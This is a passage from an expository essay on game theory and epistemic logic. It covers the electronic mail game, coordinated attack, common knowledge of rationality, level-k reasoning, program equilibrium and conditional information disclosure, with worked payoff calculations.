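Even endless confirmations can be harmless if one agent's messages are more reliable than the other's. De Jaegher and Rosenkranz attribute this result to Dimitri. Suppose A's messages fail with probability 0.01 and B's with probability 0.1. If A gets no reply to his first message, the probability that it was lost is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9 per cent. B's confirmation was probably lost, so A acts. B can rely on this, so he acts as soon as he receives a message.

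#### A mediator

In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, Dimitri (2003) introduced a mediator who gives both agents the same kind of information about the state. The agents can coordinate if the probability that a message fails is below a limit that depends on the payoffs.

In a simple version, the mediator sends each agent one message if the state is good, and each message independently fails with probability 0.1. An agent who receives his message is 90 per cent confident that the other received one, so his expected payoff from acting is 0.7. An agent who receives no message plays safe. In the good state, both act with probability 0.81 and only one acts with probability 0.18. Each agent's expected payoff is then 0.63, which is less than either gets when A observes the state himself and sends B a single message. But with the mediator, neither agent has to observe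 the state, and they need only one level of mutual knowledge to coordinate.

The mediator would be more useful if the two messages tended to arrive or fail together. If they always did, an agent who received a message would be certain that the other agent had received one too, as with a public announcement. Coles and Shorrer similarly find in *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game* that agents can coordinate when the arrivals of their messages are sufficiently correlated.

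#### Larger groups

The order in which group members pass on news also matters. Suppose three agents must act together, and only A observes the state. A could tell B and C separately and wait for a confirmation from each, which requires four messages to arrive. Or A could tell B, who tells C, who tells A, which requires only three. With ε = 0.1, the probability of acting together is 0.656 under the first arrangement and 0.729 under the second.

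Two agents can abandon an inefficient exchange by sending an unexpected message, but De Jaegher and Rosenkranz show that this may not work in a group. If A stops writing to C and wants B to pass on the news instead, B receives the same message from A as before and so cannot tell that A has changed the plan. De Jaegher and Rosenkranz conclude that larger groups need formal rules about who talks to whom. However, in *Beneficial long communication in the multiplayer electronic mail game*, De Jaegher (2015) finds that making more confirmations available can raise a group's chance of joint action, provided that its members wait for only a few.

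Agents cannot always choose how they get their information. Morris found that Rubinstein's conclusion also holds with more realistic timing of messages, and in groups whose members meet publicly but never all at once. According to Morris and Shin, Carlsson and van Damme found the same effects when two agents exchange no messages and each has a slightly inaccurate signal of the payoffs.

### Ignoring confirmations

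Agents who cannot switch off the confirmations might try to follow the one-message plan by ignoring their message counts. Binmore and Samuelson's agents can do this because they decide beforehand which messages to attend to. But once A sees that no reply has arrived, he expects to lose by acting.

A therefore has to commit to acting whenever the state is good, and he must do so before he learns the state. If B knows about this commitment, he will act out of self-interest once he receives the first message, regardless of his message count. Before the coin toss, the expected payoffs are 0.35 for A and 0.45 for B. Without a commitment, both get 0.

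B could instead promise to act if he receives any message. A would then act only after receiving a confirmation, and before the coin toss A's expected payoff would be 0.405 and B's would be 0.315. Each agent would prefer that the other make the commitment, but both gain whichever of them makes it.

A could also write "I will act" in his message. If B cannot send a confirmation, A has every reason to keep his word. If B can, A will want to break his word when no confirmation arrives, so B has to consider what would make A keep it.

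#### Choosing a whole policy in advance

Some decision theorists think that a rational agent would not need a separate commitment. Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the policy that looks best before he observes anything, and follows it even if a later observation makes another action look better. The policy gives an action for each possible count. Abram Demski argues in *Contra Common Knowledge* that choosing a policy this way does not by itself avoid Rubinstein's induction.

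The payoffs in the table above show why. They also apply when there is no limit on confirmations and each agent acts after receiving a certain number of messages. Suppose both plan to act as early as possible. In the good state, A expects 0.70 and B expects 0.90. If A takes B's policy as given and compares his own policies in advance, waiting for a confirmation raises his payoff to 0.81. This lowers B's payoff to 0.63, which B can raise to 0.73 by waiting for a second message. That in turn lowers A's payoff to 0.57, which he can raise to 0.66 by waiting for a second confirmation. Each change benefits the agent who makes it, but as the changes continue, both payoffs fall towards 0.

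If B's policy is fixed, A's best policy is to take the best action at each message count, so choosing in advance makes no difference. A's commitment worked because B knew about it and changed his own policy in response. A can escape the induction only if his choice of policy affects what B does, or at least what A expects B to do.

#### Treating one's choice as evidence

An agent who follows evidential decision theory judges an action partly by what it indicates about the rest of the world. If A and B reason alike, A's decision to wait for a confirmation is evidence that B will wait for one too, and that both will go on to demand more. Suppose A thinks that if he waits, there is a probability r that they will never act. Waiting is then worth 0.81 × (1 − r) to him. If r is greater than about 0.14, this is less than the 0.70 he gets by acting at once.

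Demski considers this only a small step towards a solution. How strongly A's choice is correlated with B's depends on their initial beliefs, and nothing ensures that those are the right ones. If A usually follows a stable policy and occasionally experiments, he knows that changing his action at one count will not change his actions at other counts. The change would be evidence about B's behaviour only if B could foresee it.

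#### Deliberating together

Demski also suggests that agents who can examine each other's reasoning could jointly reject any pair of policies that is worse for both than some other pair. In the table, this rules out never acting and every row with three or more messages. That leaves A either acting at once or waiting for one confirmation. B would need to see only how A would reason about each possible count, not A's private observations.

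But neither remaining option is an equilibrium when confirmations are endless. If A acts at once, he would gain by waiting for a confirmation, and if he waits for one, B would gain by waiting for a second message. Joint deliberation therefore works only if both agents stick to its outcome even when they could do better by deviating. Demski acknowledges this is not entirely selfish reasoning.

#### Counting less precisely

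A reader of Demski's post suggested that people would stop distinguishing between counts after about five. This produces an equilibrium if neither screen can show a number higher than 5. If A sees "5 or more", he is 90 per cent confident that B sees it too, and if B sees it, he is certain that A does, so both act. Demski replied that any such grouping seems arbitrary and fragile, and another commenter objected that it seems to require common knowledge that both agents will think in this limited way. Also, if A can still see the exact number, he no longer wants to act at a count of exactly 5, because he thinks it more likely than not that B's count is only 4.

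## Whether perfect reasoners must fail

Lederman imagines the two generals back at court, explaining to their queen that they did not attack because seventeen messages were not enough. The excuse sounds absurd, yet it seems to be the one that rational generals would have to give. Lederman presents the conflict as three claims that cannot all be true:

- Rational generals attack only if they have common belief that both will attack.
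- Messages on a lossy channel cannot give them this common belief.
- It can be rational to attack after finitely many messages.

Common belief has the same definition as common knowledge, with "believes" in place of "knows". Lederman rejects the first claim. In his view, it follows only if the generals have common belief in each other's rationality, as well as being rational.

### The premises

Lederman derives the first claim from four premises:

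1. A general attacks only if he believes that the other will attack.
2. A general who attacks believes that he is attacking.
3. Each general believes whatever follows logically from his other beliefs.
4. The generals have common belief in premises 1 to 3.

Suppose both attack. A believes that B is attacking (premise 1) and that he himself is attacking (premise 2), so he believes that both are attacking (premise 3). The same reasoning applies to B, so it is mutual belief of level 1 that both are attacking.

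If A also believes that premises 1 to 3 are true of both generals, he can apply the same reasoning to the attack he believes in and conclude that both generals believe that both are attacking, which is level 2. Each further level of belief in the attack requires one more level of belief in the premises, so only common belief in the premises leads to common belief in the attack.

Halpern and Moses reached a similar conclusion by assuming that neither general ever attacks without the other. Lederman accepts this as a requirement on protocols, but not as a description of generals who decide for themselves. A general who decides for himself hesitates because he doubts that the other will join him if he attacks.

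### The fanatic general

To show that premise 4 is essential, Lederman describes generals who have never met. Each thinks the other might be a fanatic who would attack no matter what happened to his soldiers, and that the other might suspect him of being one too. The table adapts Lederman's model.

| Situation | Who attacks | Who cannot tell this situation from the previous one | Is A a fanatic? |
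|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | | No |
| 2 | Both | B | No |
| 3 | Both | A | No |
| 4 | Both | B | Yes |
| 5 | A only | A | Yes |
| 6 | Neither | B | No |

In situations 4 and 5, A attacks although he cannot tell whether B will, which breaks premise 1. In situation 1 both generals attack rationally and each believes that the other is attacking, but they have no common belief that they will attack. A situation in which A is a fanatic is three steps away, so the generals' rationality is mutual belief of level 2 but not of level 3. A situation in which B stays in camp is four steps away, so the attack is mutual belief of level 3 but not of level 4.

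Lederman suggests that generals could get into situation 1 by each sending and receiving one note that says "I will attack only if I believe that you will". If more situations were inserted in the middle of the table, the generals could have mutual belief in their rationality to any finite level and still attack.

The model proves that a rational attack is possible without common belief. It does not predict an attack, because generals who both stayed in camp would also satisfy the premises. It is consistent with the impossibility proof for protocols, because A attacks alone in situation 5, which violates the agreement requirement.

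### Types of player

Lederman describes each agent in the electronic mail game by a type, which consists of a strategy and beliefs about the other agent's type. Each agent has two possible types, here called hasty and careful. The payoffs are those used earlier, with M = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.1.

| Type | What he believes about the other | Lowest count at which he takes the joint action |
|---|---|---|
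| Hasty A | B is certainly hasty | 1 |
| Careful A | B is hasty with probability 0.6 | 2 |
| Hasty B | A is hasty with probability 0.6 | 1 |
| Careful B | A is certainly careful | 2 |

Only hasty A is irrational. He takes the joint action with a count of 1, even though he expects to lose 11/19 by doing so because B has probably heard nothing.

His existence makes it rational for hasty B to act at a count of 1. When B's count is 1, A's count is 1 with probability 10/19 and 2 with probability 9/19. A hasty A acts at either count and a careful A only at 2, so the probability that A acts is 0.6 + 0.4 × 9/19 = 15/19. B's expected payoff from acting is 15/19 − 2 × 4/19 = 7/19, which is better than playing safe. Careful A makes the same calculation about B at a count of 2. Careful B acts at a count of 2 because he is certain that A will.

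If both agents are in fact careful, both are rational and each is certain that the other is rational. But A thinks B may be hasty, and a hasty B would think A may be irrational, so their certainty goes no further than level 1. In the good state, they act together with probability 0.729. Their expected payoffs are 0.57 for A and 0.73 for B, the same as when the agents stop after three messages.

### How much doubt is needed

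Takamiya and Tanaka (2006), in *Mutual Knowledge of Rationality in the Electronic Mail Game*, compare the agents' knowledge of the payoffs with their knowledge of each other's rationality. They assume it is common knowledge that A plays safe in the bad state, and prove that two rational agents can then act together only if the good state is mutual knowledge of a higher level than their rationality is. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge of the state. If the agents' rationality is mutual knowledge of exactly level 5, at least six messages must arrive before they can act together. If their rationality is common knowledge, no number of messages is enough, as Rubinstein found.

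The condition is necessary but not sufficient. In a counterexample, A is certainly rational, but there is a tiny chance that B is someone who always takes the joint action. A is never certain that B is rational, so their rationality is not even mutual knowledge of level 1. Both still play safe at every count, because the chance is too small to make the risk worthwhile for A.

In Lederman's table, a hasty B would have to assign a probability of at least 11/30, or about 37 per cent, to A being hasty. Takamiya and Tanaka also describe longer chains of types, which require less irrationality because an agent need only suspect that the other is slightly hastier than himself. With the payoffs used here, each pair of types in the chain must be at least 11/19 as likely as the next, more careful pair. In a chain of ten pairs, the probability of the pair that contains an irrational agent can therefore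 be as low as 0.3 per cent.

The drawback is that the most careful agents in this chain, who are also the most common, wait until nine messages have arrived. In the good state, nine messages arrive 39 per cent of the time if one message in ten fails, but 99 per cent of the time if one in a thousand fails. On a reliable channel, a very small proportion of irrational agents can therefore restore most of the coordination that Rubinstein's argument rules out, provided that the suspicion is spread along the chain in the right way.

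### Stipulating common knowledge of rationality

Lederman denies that the paradox returns if we add to the story that the generals have common belief in their rationality. He agrees that they then cannot rationally attack, but does not find this paradoxical. The intuition about seventeen messages concerned what it could make sense for a general to do, and he does not think we have any such intuition about generals with this common belief. If people do attack rationally, it follows only that they lack it.

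More broadly, he argues that decision theory specifies what an agent should do given her beliefs. It does not require her to be certain of the laws of physics, and he sees no reason why it should require her to be certain that somebody else is rational. He compares common knowledge of rationality to the assumption in classical physics that objects have no size. That assumption often gives the right answer about how objects move, but this gives an engineer no reason to conclude that bridges have no length.

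The reply seems right about what rationality requires. Flawless reasoning does not by itself lead to failure, because an agent can reason flawlessly while doubting the other's rationality. But Rubinstein's theorem still holds for agents who have common knowledge of their rationality, so anyone who thinks that two such agents would find a way to act together has a paradox to explain.

### Whether coordination requires common knowledge

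Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi draw a different lesson in their 1995 textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge*, calling common knowledge "a prerequisite for day-to-day activities of coordination and agreement". Lederman objects that the theorems support this only within certain models. If agents have common knowledge of their rationality and of other background facts, they need common knowledge to coordinate. But he thinks the two puzzles' absurd consequences are a reason to reject the assumption that agents have common knowledge of their rationality and these background facts.

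The textbook's claim is correct for agents who must never act alone, because any protocol that guarantees this makes the joint action common knowledge. The claim does not cover two friends arranging dinner, because they do not need that guarantee.

In *Common Knowledge, Common Attitudes, and Social Reasoning* (2021), Thomason defends a role for common belief in everyday life. He means a belief adopted for a particular decision, and it can depend on the stakes as well as the evidence. He normally believes that his accountant receives his emails. If a missing email would lead to a large fine, he stops believing this and asks for confirmation. When he learns that the deadline has been extended, he believes it again, even though he has no new evidence that the email arrived.

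People can form common beliefs in the same way. If Ann tells Bob she will be home this afternoon, she assumes that he heard, that he assumes she knows this, and so on, unless something suggests otherwise. Thomason proposes a logic with a default rule that covers all these levels at once, so Ann does not have to check each one.

The generals face too much danger to rely on such defaults. Thomason complains that Lederman ignores the size of the risk. If defeat would be a catastrophe and victory only moderately good, the generals should stay in camp, and if defeat hardly matters, they should attack without sending any messages. For cases in between, Thomason supposes that a message is about as likely to fail as to arrive and that attacking without sending one would not be sensible for A. He argues that attacking is then no more sensible after any number of messages, because A has no more reason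 than before to expect B to attack.

On this view, people who attack after thirteen messages have merely lost patience. Thomason compares them to a nervous driver at a dark junction who looks left, then right, then left again, and finally pulls out because he realises he could keep looking forever. Thomason no longer finds Rubinstein's result counterintuitive when he imagines the players of the electronic mail game as programs that maximise their payoffs.

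Lederman describes a patient and clear-headed general. When he receives his fourth message, he notes that B has received three and does not know that this one arrived. He can list the missing levels of knowledge. But he thinks any sensible person would attack after three messages, so he expects B to attack and attacks too.

The disagreement is about where this expectation comes from. If A can predict B's action only by imagining B's reasoning about A, Thomason is right that more messages do not help. But A may have other evidence. Lederman's own account of everyday coordination relies on people's experience of what others have done in similar situations, and Demski likewise recommends predicting behaviour from past behaviour. A general who knows that officers in B's army usually attack after three messages has a good reason to attack that does not depend on common belief.

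Thomason also replies that a general who attacks may do so in the hopeful belief that common belief exists. This is possible, but it makes Thomason's position hard to test, because we could attribute such a belief to anyone who attacks.

### Whether anyone has common knowledge

If common knowledge never occurs, people must be able to coordinate without it. A familiar argument that it never occurs is that a finite mind cannot hold infinitely many beliefs. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, considers this argument weak because he effortlessly knows, for every number n above zero, that there are not exactly n unicorns.

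His own argument is about how accurately people can judge what others see. Roman and Columba, two ideal reasoners, are contestants in a game show. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with another boat. If the new boat's mast is taller and both contestants press their buttons, each gets $1,000. A contestant who presses alone, or presses when the new mast is not taller, pays $100. The new mast is 300 cm tall.

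Suppose the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman. People's perceptions differ a little, so for all he knows it looks 299 cm tall to Columba. If it did, for all she knew it would look 298 cm tall to Roman, and so on. After 200 steps, the chain reaches a case where the mast looks only 100 cm tall. Roman and Columba therefore lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, although both can plainly see that it is. They should obviously still press their buttons, since each needs to be only about 9 per cent confident that the other will.

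Thomason replies that a similar argument about Roman alone would prove that the mast looks every possible height to him. If it looks 300 cm tall, it also looks very slightly shorter, and so on down to nothing. This resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else. But Lederman's argument only requires Roman to be unsure how the mast looks to Columba, not how it looks to himself.

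Thomason also considers a version without small differences in appearance. Two people receive consecutive whole numbers greater than 1, and each sees only his own. Suppose one gets 2 and the other 3. The person with 3 has to allow that the other has 4, and someone with 4 would have to allow that the other has 5, and so on. They therefore cannot have common belief that both numbers are below a million. Thomason thinks people would get round this by settling on a convenient limit such as 10, or by gambling.

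Demski's argument is more general. Common knowledge requires everyone to be absolutely certain that they have it, but even at a public announcement, nobody can be absolutely certain that everyone else was paying attention. He also questions the usual model of knowledge, which divides situations into separate groups whose members an agent cannot tell apart. Someone looking at a cup on a desk cannot distinguish its position from one a hair's breadth away. If indistinguishability carried over from each position to the next, as the model requires, she could not tell whether the cup was at one end of the desk or the other.

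If Demski is right, nobody has common knowledge of rationality either, so the assumption behind Rubinstein's theorem is never exactly true. But coordination can still fail without that assumption. Demski suspects that a fairly high degree of common p-belief in rationality would be enough for the induction. Takamiya and Tanaka's counterexample supports this, since its agents have common p-belief in their rationality for a p very close to 1 and never act together.

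### Experiments with people

Lederman cites several experiments to support his intuition that attacking makes sense. The economist Colin Camerer ran the ones closest to Rubinstein's setting, in which people played the electronic mail game. According to Lederman, when people first play close variants of this game, they are comparatively likely to take the joint action after only a few messages. These first attempts do not show whether people would still do so after learning from experience how long others wait.

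In another experiment on Lederman's list, Kyle Thomas and others in 2014 varied how participants learned the payoffs of a risky joint action. Participants heard the payoffs over a loudspeaker, from a messenger who informed both partners, or separately. More participants attempted the joint action after the loudspeaker announcement than in the other two cases. The experiment compared public with private news, so it is closer to the story of the professor from Maine than to a long exchange of confirmations. Lederman argues that the result shows only that people respond to an informal sense of what is out in the open, not that this sense consists of infinitely many levels of knowledge.

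The third experiment, by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels in 2004, is further from the original game. It tested the theory of global games, in which players exchange no messages and decide whether to join an attack based on information about its payoff. The experiment compared public and private information. According to *Coordination under limited depth of reasoning* (Kneeland, 2016), the main findings from such experiments are that people attack once their information passes a threshold, and that they behave differently when it is public. Kneeland finds that equilibrium theory mispredicts the effects of public and private information, while models with limited depth of reasoning predict behaviour in both cases.

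These are called level-k models. A level-0 agent follows some simple rule, a level-1 agent chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 agent chooses the best response to level 1, and so on. Lederman takes the success of these models as evidence that people lack common knowledge of rationality, but concedes that it is not proof.

But his careful agents can reason to any depth and merely doubt that the other is rational, whereas level-k models are usually interpreted as describing people who cannot reason any further. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, propose a way to test this interpretation without separate measures of ability. Only the doubt would carry over to perfect reasoners, so behaviour that results from limited ability is weak evidence of what they would do.

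### Whether deeper reasoners do worse

A level-k calculation for the electronic mail game shows that deeper reasoning can lower the agents' payoffs. In this calculation, a level-0 agent takes the joint action whenever he knows the state is good. The table gives the results when both agents have the same level, with M = 1 and L = 2.

| Level of both agents | A acts from a count of | B acts from a count of | Chance of acting together in the good state, ε = 0.1 | Same, ε = 0.001 |
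|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 0.31 | 0.989 |
| 50 | 26 | 26 | 0.005 | 0.950 |

Each extra level of reasoning makes the agents wait for one more message before they act. Deep reasoners therefore hardly ever act together on a channel that often loses messages. On a reliable channel, even agents who reason through fifty levels usually succeed, and failure is certain only if their depth of reasoning is unlimited.

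The figures depend heavily on the level-0 rule. If a level-0 agent instead chose at random with equal probability, a level-1 agent would be only 50 per cent confident that the other would act. He needs to be two-thirds confident to act himself, so he would play safe at every count, and so would agents at all higher levels.

Demski gives another example in which further reasoning hurts the players. Two people each name an amount between $0 and $100. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named it gets a $10 bonus unless they tie. Each wants to name slightly less than the other, so players who follow this reasoning to the end finish at or near $0. Players who guess what the other will say and name an amount just below it can both do much better.

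A slight inability to keep count can also help agents coordinate. In *The E-Mail Game Revisited* (2002), Dulleck considers agents who lose track of the messages for a while and so skip some steps of the induction. Suppose B cannot tell a count of 3 from a count of 4, this is common knowledge, and A acts at any count of 4 or more. When B's count is 3 or 4, the probability that A's count is at least 4 is about 71 per cent, just above the two-thirds B needs to act. B therefore acts at both counts, so A can safely act at a count of 4, and the induction stops.

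Deeper reasoning can make agents less cautious. When the penalty for acting alone is only 0.5, the induction runs towards lower message counts, so if level-0 agents wait for many messages, deeper reasoners act after fewer.

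## Why predicting a strategy does not reveal a private observation

Suppose B has a copy of A's program, or can simulate A so accurately that he is never wrong about what A would do in a given situation. If the two exchanged no messages, B would still not know whether to take the joint action in the electronic mail game, because A's choice depends on the state, which only A has seen.

### From strategy to action

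Halpern, in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*, notes that a protocol is essentially what game theorists call a strategy. Both determine an agent's action from his local state, which contains all the information he has. The argument then has four steps:

1. A's strategy gives an action for each observation A might make.
2. If B predicts A perfectly, he knows this whole list of observations and actions.
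3. What A actually does also depends on which observation he has made.
4. Without evidence about that observation, B can only give each of A's actions a probability, by adding up the probabilities of the observations that lead to it.

For example, if A takes the joint action only in the good state, and B has no evidence about the state, B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A will act. Simulating A more accurately cannot improve this estimate, because B already predicts A's strategy perfectly.

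If A did the same thing whatever he observed, B could predict his action from his strategy. But such a strategy is no use in this game, because the players gain from acting together in one state and lose from it in the other.

Halpern gives the example of poker, where a player's local state might include his cards, the bets he has seen and whatever he knows about the other players' strategies. A player who knew exactly how her opponent plays every hand would still not know which hand he holds. But if he bets high only with strong cards, she could infer from a high bet that he has them. B could likewise infer the good state from seeing A take the joint action, but B has to choose before he can see A's choice.

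### What the two classic results already assume

In the coordinated attack problem, each general already knows the other's strategy. Halpern and Moses assume that the generals follow a predetermined protocol, and they model the generals by the set of all courses of events that the protocol allows. Any fact that holds throughout this set is common knowledge, even between agents who observe nothing. This includes what each general would do after every possible sequence of messages. So a general who wonders whether his last message arrived already knows what the other will do in either case, and he would learn nothing new by reading the other's source code.

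In any equilibrium of the electronic mail game, too, a player can know the other's strategy without knowing the other's count. When A's count is 1, he knows that B plays safe at a count of 0, but he does not know whether B's count is 0.

More accurate prediction can make coordination harder. Lederman's two careful agents act together once their counts reach 2, because A thinks B is probably a hasty type who acts at a count of 1. If A could read B's program, he would see that B waits for a count of 2. A would then expect to lose by acting at a count of 2, so he would wait for another message. If B could read A's new program, he would wait for another message too. Repeating this reasoning leads back to Rubinstein's result, in which neither ever acts.

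### The game without a channel

Suppose A and B play the electronic mail game with the usual payoffs but no way to send messages. A sees the state. B does not, but can predict A's strategy perfectly. A has four strategies that do not involve chance.

| A in the good state | A in the bad state | Probability that A takes the joint action | B's expected payoff from the joint action | B's payoff from playing safe |
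|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Safe | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Joint | Joint | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Safe | Joint | 0.5 | −2 | 0 |
| Safe | Safe | 0 | −2 | 0 |

B does best by playing safe whichever strategy he predicts A will use. In the second row, he plays safe even though he is certain that A will take the joint action, because he would lose 2 by joining in if the state is bad. A can predict this, so A plays safe too, and both get 0. If both could see the state, each could expect 0.5. Even with a single message that fails one time in ten, A could expect 0.35 and B 0.45 if both followed the plan.

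As in the electronic mail game, B would act without a message if A always acted in the good state and that state's probability were high enough (here, above two-thirds). But B would be relying on how often the state is good, and he would still lose 2 whenever it was bad.

### What prediction is good for

Agents who have no private observations may still fail to coordinate because they cannot tell which equilibrium the other has in mind. Predicting the other's strategy solves this problem. In Schelling's department store example, if Robert can predict that Liz will try the second floor, he can go there without discussing it with her first.

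If Liz and Robert try to predict each other by simulation, each simulation contains another and the process may never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes programs that avoid this by choosing an action without simulating, with a small probability, and otherwise simulating the other program. Suppose Liz and Robert each use a program that picks the second floor with probability 0.01 and otherwise copies what the other's program would do. The chain of simulations ends after 100 steps on average, and both go to the second floor. But if Liz finds the second floor closed, Robert can predict only that she will go elsewhere if it is closed, not that she has found it closed.

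Revealing a strategy can also change what the other agent does. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), A moves first and judges each move by the worst outcome it could lead to. If B reveals nothing, A moves right and B gets a payoff of 2. If B truthfully reveals how he would respond to a move to the left, A moves left and B gets 3. B reveals only his strategy, as he has no private observation to report in this game.

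### Program equilibrium

Agents who can read each other's programs can also make credible commitments. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who submit programs to a shared computer instead of choosing actions directly. Each program can read the other's text. The main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

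Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, so he gets at most what he would get if both defected. The two identical programs therefore form a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

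Tennenholtz also proved that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that some combination of strategies in the original game would give, as long as each player gets at least as much as he could secure if the others tried to minimize his payoff.

Tennenholtz's example is fragile, because two programs with the same purpose defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. A less fragile program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, considering only proofs up to a certain length. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program, which cooperates with a copy of itself if the length limit is high enough.

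Duclaux and colleagues also vary how transparent the programs are to each other. Each program receives a set of probabilities for what the other program might be. At one extreme, these probabilities identify the other program exactly, and at the other they reveal nothing about it, which returns the players to the original game. Even full transparency reveals only the other player's program, not the private observation that the program receives.

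The programs in all these examples have no private observations, so the two texts together determine what the players do. If A's program also takes the state as an input, its text determines his strategy, but his action also depends on the state. In the game without a channel, B can secure 0 by playing safe, and he expects less than 0 from any plan in which he sometimes takes the joint action. Every program equilibrium therefore gives both players 0, so Tennenholtz's theorem does not make any better payoffs possible.

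#### Replacing confirmations

Readable programs are more useful when there is a channel, because they can provide the commitment that A needs to ignore missing confirmations. Suppose that before the coin toss, A and B submit programs that they cannot change later and that each program can read the other:

- A's program takes the joint action whenever the state is good, and ignores confirmations.
- B's program takes the joint action if at least one message arrives and A's program is the one just described. Otherwise it plays safe.

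This is a program equilibrium. If A submitted any other program, B would always play safe and A could get no more than 0, which is less than the one-message plan gives him. B cannot gain by changing his program either. B's program has to check A's, because otherwise A would prefer a program that waits for a confirmation. Readable programs can therefore replace every confirmation, but not the first message, which is B's only evidence about the state.

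### Copies, shared surroundings and shared randomness

#### Identical copies

When A and B are copies of the same program, B can count on A to do the same as him only if both have the same input. B can examine himself to find out what the program does on seeing a good state, a bad state or nothing. He knows that he has seen nothing and that A has seen either a good state or a bad one, but he doesn't know which.

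Tennenholtz's general theorem relies on copies of a program behaving differently. All the players submit the same text, but the program looks up which player it is acting for and plays that player's part. Each player then cares whether the others' texts match his own, not whether their actions do.

#### A shared environment

B may see something that tells him what A has seen. Halpern and Moses consider the extreme case, in which processors get all their knowledge from a memory they share. Anything one of them knows is then common knowledge.

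A less perfect shared environment may be enough. Suppose the players still cannot communicate, but B has his own instrument that measures the state correctly 80 per cent of the time. A takes the joint action in the good state, and B takes it when his instrument reads "good". When A acts, he is 80 per cent confident that B will join him, and when B acts, he is 80 per cent confident that the state is good. Both exceed the two-thirds confidence they need to act, and each has an expected payoff of 0.2 before the coin toss.

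This works without messages, but it depends on B's evidence about the state. B combines that evidence with his prediction of A's strategy to form a belief about what A will do. If the instrument were right only half the time, B's expected payoff from acting would again be −0.5, however well he could predict A.

#### Shared random numbers

Two agents who agree on a list of random numbers before they part can later make the same random choice, such as which floor of a store to go to, without communicating. The list correlates their actions but gives neither agent information about what has happened since. Suppose A and B in the game without a channel share a coin toss that is independent of the state. On heads, A takes the joint action if the state is good, and B takes it regardless. Heads is equally likely in both states, so B's expected payoff is still −0.5 whenever he acts.

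Shared randomness does not lower the limit of 1/R on the worst-case probability of disagreement either. The proof compares only the generals' probabilities of attacking, so it holds even if both use the same coin tosses. If the generals shared the key in advance, A would not have to send it, but B would still need messages to reach a higher level.

Shared randomness is more useful for prediction itself. With three players, if each program simulates both of the others nearly every time it runs, each run starts almost two new simulations on average, and the number of simulations grows exponentially. A shared random signal can make all the programs stop simulating at the same depth. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

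### Conditional disclosure

An agent can also tell the other what he has seen, but he may have reasons not to. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 proposes a division without knowing whether country 2's army is strong or weak. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers so little that country 2 will fight if its army is strong.

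Country 2 could prevent this by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it will not attack while each is equally likely to be the weak point, but it would attack if it knew which one was. A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens even though both sides would be better off with a settlement.

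DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that commits a country to actions and disclosures that depend on the other country's device. Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if country 1's device commits country 1 to offering a fair division and not exploiting the weak point. Otherwise, country 2 discloses nothing and punishes country 1.

Devices of this kind can provably achieve any efficient outcome in equilibrium, as long as each player expects a payoff at least as high as the others could hold him to while keeping their own information secret. In earlier work by Forges, players could make conditional commitments but could not prove what they knew. This limited them to outcomes in which nobody gains by lying, which rules out many efficient settlements because a weak country would claim to be strong.

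The devices in this proof recognise only one another. DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe programs that cooperate with any program that would disclose and cooperate in return. These programs sometimes cooperate unconditionally so that their simulations end, which makes them slightly exploitable. If they do so with probability 0.01, a player who deviates can gain at most about 2 per cent of the game's highest payoff.

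#### What disclosure needs from the channel

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, every disclosure reaches its recipient. If A could disclose the state to B in this way, each could expect 0.5 in the running example instead of 0. On a lossy channel, a disclosure can be lost like any other message. A's program can determine whether he sends it but not whether it arrives, so the expected payoffs fall to those of the one-message plan.

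Reading the other country's program does help to interpret silence. Suppose country 2 agrees to disclose its strength but the report never arrives. Country 1 might mistake the silence for a refusal and carry out a punishment, unless it can read country 2's program and tell that the report was lost. Even then, it does not know whether country 2's army is strong, so it cannot make the right offer.

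#### What disclosure needs from verification

The recipient may also need proof that the disclosure is true. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that nobody can disclose a false type. Proof hardly matters in the electronic mail game, because A gains nothing if B takes the joint action in the bad state. But a weak country gains by pretending to be strong.

A cryptographic commitment can show that a sender chose his report earlier and has not changed it, but not that the report is true. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) defines a commitment scheme in which a sender fixes a bit, 0 or 1, without revealing it, and later reveals it in a way that guarantees it is the same bit. A general who saw a prepared enemy could commit to the bit for "unprepared" and later reveal it without breaking the scheme's rules. To check whether the report is true, the recipient needs some evidence about what the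 general saw, such as an inspection.

Each agent must also be sure that the program he has read is the one that controls the other's behaviour, which DiGiovanni and Clifton consider an obstacle in practice. They also warn that an agent who shares his full source code may give away his private information before he has decided to disclose it.

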